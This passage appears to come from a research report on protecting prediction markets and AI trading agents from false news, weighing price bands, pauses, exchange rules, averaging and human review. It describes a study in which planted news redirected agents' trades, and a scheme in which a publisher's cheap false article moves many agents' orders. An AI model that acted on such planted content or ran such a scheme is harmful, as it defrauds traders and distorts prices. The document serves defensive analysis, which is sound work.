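Wang and Saxena's success rate counts a changed decision the same way whether the agent trades $16,000 or $1,000, so it would make a good order limit look useless. In 95.1% of their 2,730 successful runs, the agent changed its action, for example from holding to selling. In the rest, it changed only the number of shares. A better measure for future tests would be the money traded in the attacker's direction, alongside the profit lost on true news because of the limit.

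### Price bands and pauses in stock markets

US stock exchanges automatically pause trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. Each stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% in each direction for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. It then reopens with an auction, which collects orders and fills them at a single price, so a trader who reacted in a millisecond has little advantage over one who spent four minutes checking the news.

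Under separate market-wide rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a fall of 20% stops trading for the rest of the day. The false report of explosions at the White House moved the index by only about 1%, so it would not have triggered a halt. The false tariff headline of 2025 moved the index much further, but upward, and the market-wide halts apply only to falls.

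Stock exchanges can also halt trading in a company's shares while they ask the company about a report. The SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days when it doubts the accuracy of public information. In February 2021 it suspended trading in 15 companies' shares at once because of questionable trading and social media activity. These powers work better against false news than a price band does, because they give officials time to check whether the news is true.

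Price bands are harder to apply to event contracts than to shares. A large company's shares rarely gain 5% in five minutes, but a contract trading at 30 cents should jump to nearly $1 when the event happens. A narrow band would have stopped traders from pricing in true news when Musk announced the release of Grok 4. A pause also prevents selling by traders who know a report is false, so it helps only if somebody uses the time to check the report.

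Pauses can speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before one begins. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in its main index of large companies and an early close after a 7% fall. On 7 January the index reached both limits within half an hour of the market opening, and regulators suspended the system that evening.

### The rules at Kalshi and Polymarket

CFTC regulations require US prediction markets to have controls that can pause or halt trading, but leave each exchange to decide when to use them. The regulations don't impose fixed price bands like those for stocks.

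Cancelling trades is much harder than pausing trading. Kalshi's *Trade Cancellation Rule Update* (2025) limits cancellations to trades caused by platform malfunctions or erroneous orders, and Kalshi generally won't cancel even erroneous trades except in extraordinary circumstances. A trader must request a review within 15 minutes and pay $10,000, which Kalshi refunds only if its own platform was entirely at fault. Kalshi then estimates the contract's fair value at the time of the trade. Trades within 20 cents of that value stand, and Kalshi decides whether to cancel those outside the range. Traders can't appeal Kalshi's decision.

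This rule would give little help to the owner of an agent deceived about the plant. The agent would have read the news and traded as designed, which would be hard to call a malfunction. Kalshi can use the last price as the fair value, and if the contract climbed gradually from 35 to 60 cents, every trade would be within 20 cents of the one before. Even if Kalshi set the fair value at 30 cents, all trades up to 50 cents would stand. In the thin market, the deceived agents would have spent only about $223 above that price, far less than the $10,000 fee.

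Polymarket's US exchange, which is separate from its overseas platform, may review circumstances that could affect the reliability of a contract's underlying event before the contract pays out, and its decision on the outcome is final (Polymarket US, 2026). Such a review could help if someone corrupted the settlement source, but it would not compensate traders who bought at 60 cents because of a false article and sold at a loss before settlement. Under the rulebook, the company also has no duty to verify information displayed on its trading system.

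Under one of its rules, a participant may authorize only a natural person to trade for them at that person's own discretion, so an AI agent can't fill that role. But individual participants may act as their own authorized users, and the rule leaves unclear whether they may let a program choose the trades. Either way, the participant is responsible for every order placed through the account.

Polymarket US's *Market Integrity* says a control desk watches trading in real time for unusual activity. The National Futures Association, a self-regulatory body for the US derivatives industry, also looks for rule violations and helps investigate them. A sudden rise in the plant contract might attract the desk's attention, but the trading alone wouldn't show that a false article had caused the rise.

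### Limits on large positions

Exchanges also limit how much of a contract one trader can hold. Kalshi (2025) had separate rules on position limits and position accountability, which requires traders to report to the exchange once their holdings pass a certain size. A 2024 filing by Kalshi appears to raise the limit on one index contract from $25,000 to $1 million per price level for each member.

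Position limits make it harder for one wealthy trader to push up a price. They would hardly affect the plant scheme, in which the publisher spends $74 and the agents' many owners supply the rest of the money. Even in a market as deep as the one on JD Vance, thousands of agents could spend the $333,000 needed to raise the price from 35 to 60 cents without any agent holding more than $50 of contracts. A limit on the agents' combined holdings would address this, but the exchange would have to know which accounts used agents that had read the same report.

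### Emergency powers

An exchange has wider powers in an emergency. Kalshi (2021) described a rule that required two managers or two directors to authorize an emergency measure and the chief executive to approve it. The Commodity Exchange Act also lets the CFTC order an exchange to act in an emergency, which the Act defines to include actual or threatened manipulation.

A dispute in July 2026 showed that the CFTC can also block an emergency measure. A court had ordered Kalshi to void and refund trades by certain users in Michigan. In its *DCM Notice of Market Emergency and Emergency Rule Filing* (2026), dated 12 July, Kalshi declared that the situation required an immediate rule. It planned to sell those users' positions at market prices and pay them the difference if they would otherwise lose money. The CFTC (2026) put the rule on hold. This suggests that forcing traders out of their positions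 is legally risky, even for an exchange acting under a court order, though the case did not involve false news.

### Prices averaged over time

News organizations, lenders and company boards can use an average over several days instead of the latest price, which reduces the effect of a brief jump. If a price rises by *d* for *h* hours, the average over *H* hours rises by *d* × *h*/*H*. A six-hour jump from 0.30 to 0.60 raises a three-day average by 0.30 × 6/72 = 0.025, to 0.325. In 2004, the price of President Bush's re-election contract briefly collapsed. Even if it had stayed 44 points too low for six full minutes, the three-day average would have fallen by only 0.06 points.

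Averaging delays true news as much as false news. If the regulator really approved the plant and the price rose from 0.30 to 0.95, the three-day average would be only 0.35 after six hours and 0.52 after a day. A lender could wait, but a journalist reporting that day's events probably wouldn't. Averaging also protects against false news only if someone corrects it quickly. Nobody exposed the fake Los Angeles poll for several days, which was long enough to affect most of a three-day average.

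MetaDAO, an organization on the Solana blockchain, uses average prices when it applies Hanson's futarchy to projects that issue crypto tokens. As in the earlier chief executive example, each proposal has two conditional markets, "pass" and "fail". After about three days, the proposal passes if the average "pass" price exceeds the average "fail" price by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 3% and both prices start equal. A false report that raised the "pass" price by 30% would have to keep it there for more than seven hours to change the decision.

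MetaDAO also limits how far the price recorded for the average can move at each update. If the limit is 0.001 a minute and the actual price jumps from 0.30 to 0.60 for one hour, the recorded price reaches only 0.36 before it starts to fall, and the jump affects the average one fifth as much as it would without the limit. The limit does not reduce the effect of a six-hour jump that ends well before the decision, because the recorded price has time to reach 0.60 and its slow fall afterwards raises the average by as much as its slow rise had lowered it. Combining an average with a limit on changes therefore works best against short shocks and last-minute ones.

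### How a human review could work

Suppose an exchange reviews any contract whose price moves by more than 10 cents in an hour. The plant contract rises from 30 to 60 cents, and the exchange pauses trading. The reviewer first looks for the report behind the move and its earliest publication. This may show that several articles come from one post on an unknown site. The reviewer then checks for independent confirmation from a second reporter with their own source.

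Next, the reviewer contacts the party named in the story. In this case, the regulator's press office could say within minutes that it has made no decision. It might also decline to comment, which would neither confirm nor refute the article. The exchange should publish any answer to all traders at the same time. A published denial could help more than the pause itself, because a story on an obscure site might otherwise never be denied.

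The reviewer also checks who bought contracts shortly before publication. The publisher of the false article bought early, but someone who knew of a genuine approval might have done the same. Early trades are therefore a reason to investigate the buyer for manipulation or insider trading, but they don't show that the report is false. Polymarket US requires participants to cooperate with its investigations, so it could ask the buyer for information. On Polymarket's overseas platform, a reviewer may see only a wallet address.

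An agent's owner can run a similar check before any order above the agent's limit. The owner can see what the agent read, which the exchange normally can't. The owner may stop the agent or refuse the order, but only the exchange, a regulator or a court can stop everyone's trading. A newspaper or company board can decline to use the price until the review ends.

Cancelling trades should be the last resort. It would take profits from people who had correctly bet against the false report. It would also reward carelessness, because an agent could buy on every dramatic story, keep the gains when the story was true and get its money back when it was false.

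### Most flags would be wrong

Even a careful reviewer would raise many false alarms if false reports caused few of the large price moves. Suppose false reports cause 10 of 1,000 large moves. A reviewer might correctly flag 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flag 20% of the other 990, which is 198 moves. Only 9 of the 207 flags, about 4%, would be correct.

Language models would do worse if they flagged 98% of false reports and 46% of true ones, the rates from Zhang and Stadie's verification test. The table applies those rates to the same 1,000 price moves.

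| Reviewer | Moves from false reports flagged | Other moves flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (catches 90%, wrongly flags 20%) | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| Language model (98%, 46%) | 9.8 | 455 | 2% |
| Model first, then person | 8.8 | 91 | 9% |
| Person with a better check (90%, 1%) | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |

The third row assumes that the person and the model make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both would probably be suspicious of surprising stories from little-known sites, so the true figure would be lower than 9%. The last row shows the value of reducing false alarms. Asking the regulator might bring the false alarm rate down toward 1%, which rereading the article is unlikely to do.

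The 10-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If false reports caused 100 of the 1,000 moves, 33% of the person's flags and 19% of the model's would be correct. An exchange could raise the share of reviewed moves caused by false reports by reviewing only those that follow a single unconfirmed report, since that would exclude most ordinary price changes.

Review can still be useful when few flags are correct, but the low share limits which responses to a flag are justified. With 9 correct flags and 198 mistaken ones, acting on every flag is worthwhile only if stopping a false move prevents at least 22 times as much harm as interrupting a true one causes. For the model alone, the ratio is about 46. A phone call or a short warning beside the price could easily meet that test. A long pause might meet it when a large loan or a company's future depends on the price,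 but cancelling trades on a flag alone almost never would.

### Objections to pauses and reviewers

Pauses delay trading on true news as well as false news. Traders who need to sell can't, and trading may move to another platform that lists a similar contract. Journalists would then quote that platform's price. A short pause limits these problems, but it may end before the regulator's press office opens.

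Reviewers would also face pressure from people with money at stake. The traders who threatened Fabian wanted him to change one sentence about a missile, and a reviewer could affect just as many bets by extending a pause. Requiring two people to approve each decision, and keeping their names private until it is final, would make threats and bribes less effective but would also slow the review.

A reviewer who phones the regulator learns whether the report is true before traders do. In the earlier example, which assumed a market as deep as the one on Vance, that knowledge was worth about $126,000 on average. CFTC regulations require exchanges to bar their employees from trading on the exchange where they work, and Polymarket US has its own rule for people with inside information. A reviewer could still tip off a friend, so the exchange would need to record who knew about each review and compare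 those records with later trades.

Slow distortions are harder to deal with because they may never trigger a review. If a series of false reports raised the plant contract by 2 cents a day, it would go from 30 to 60 cents in 15 days without a single large jump. A three-day average would offer almost no protection either, since it would trail the price by only about 3 cents. The exchange could review some contracts at random, but it would find few cases because most quiet contracts have nothing wrong. An agent's owner can do better by rerunning a forecast without each important article to see which ones it depends on. This could reveal that the whole case for approval rests on one unconfirmed report, even if the price has barely moved. The method requires an extra forecast for every article removed, and it can miss planted reports that support one another, since removing any one leaves the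 others in place.
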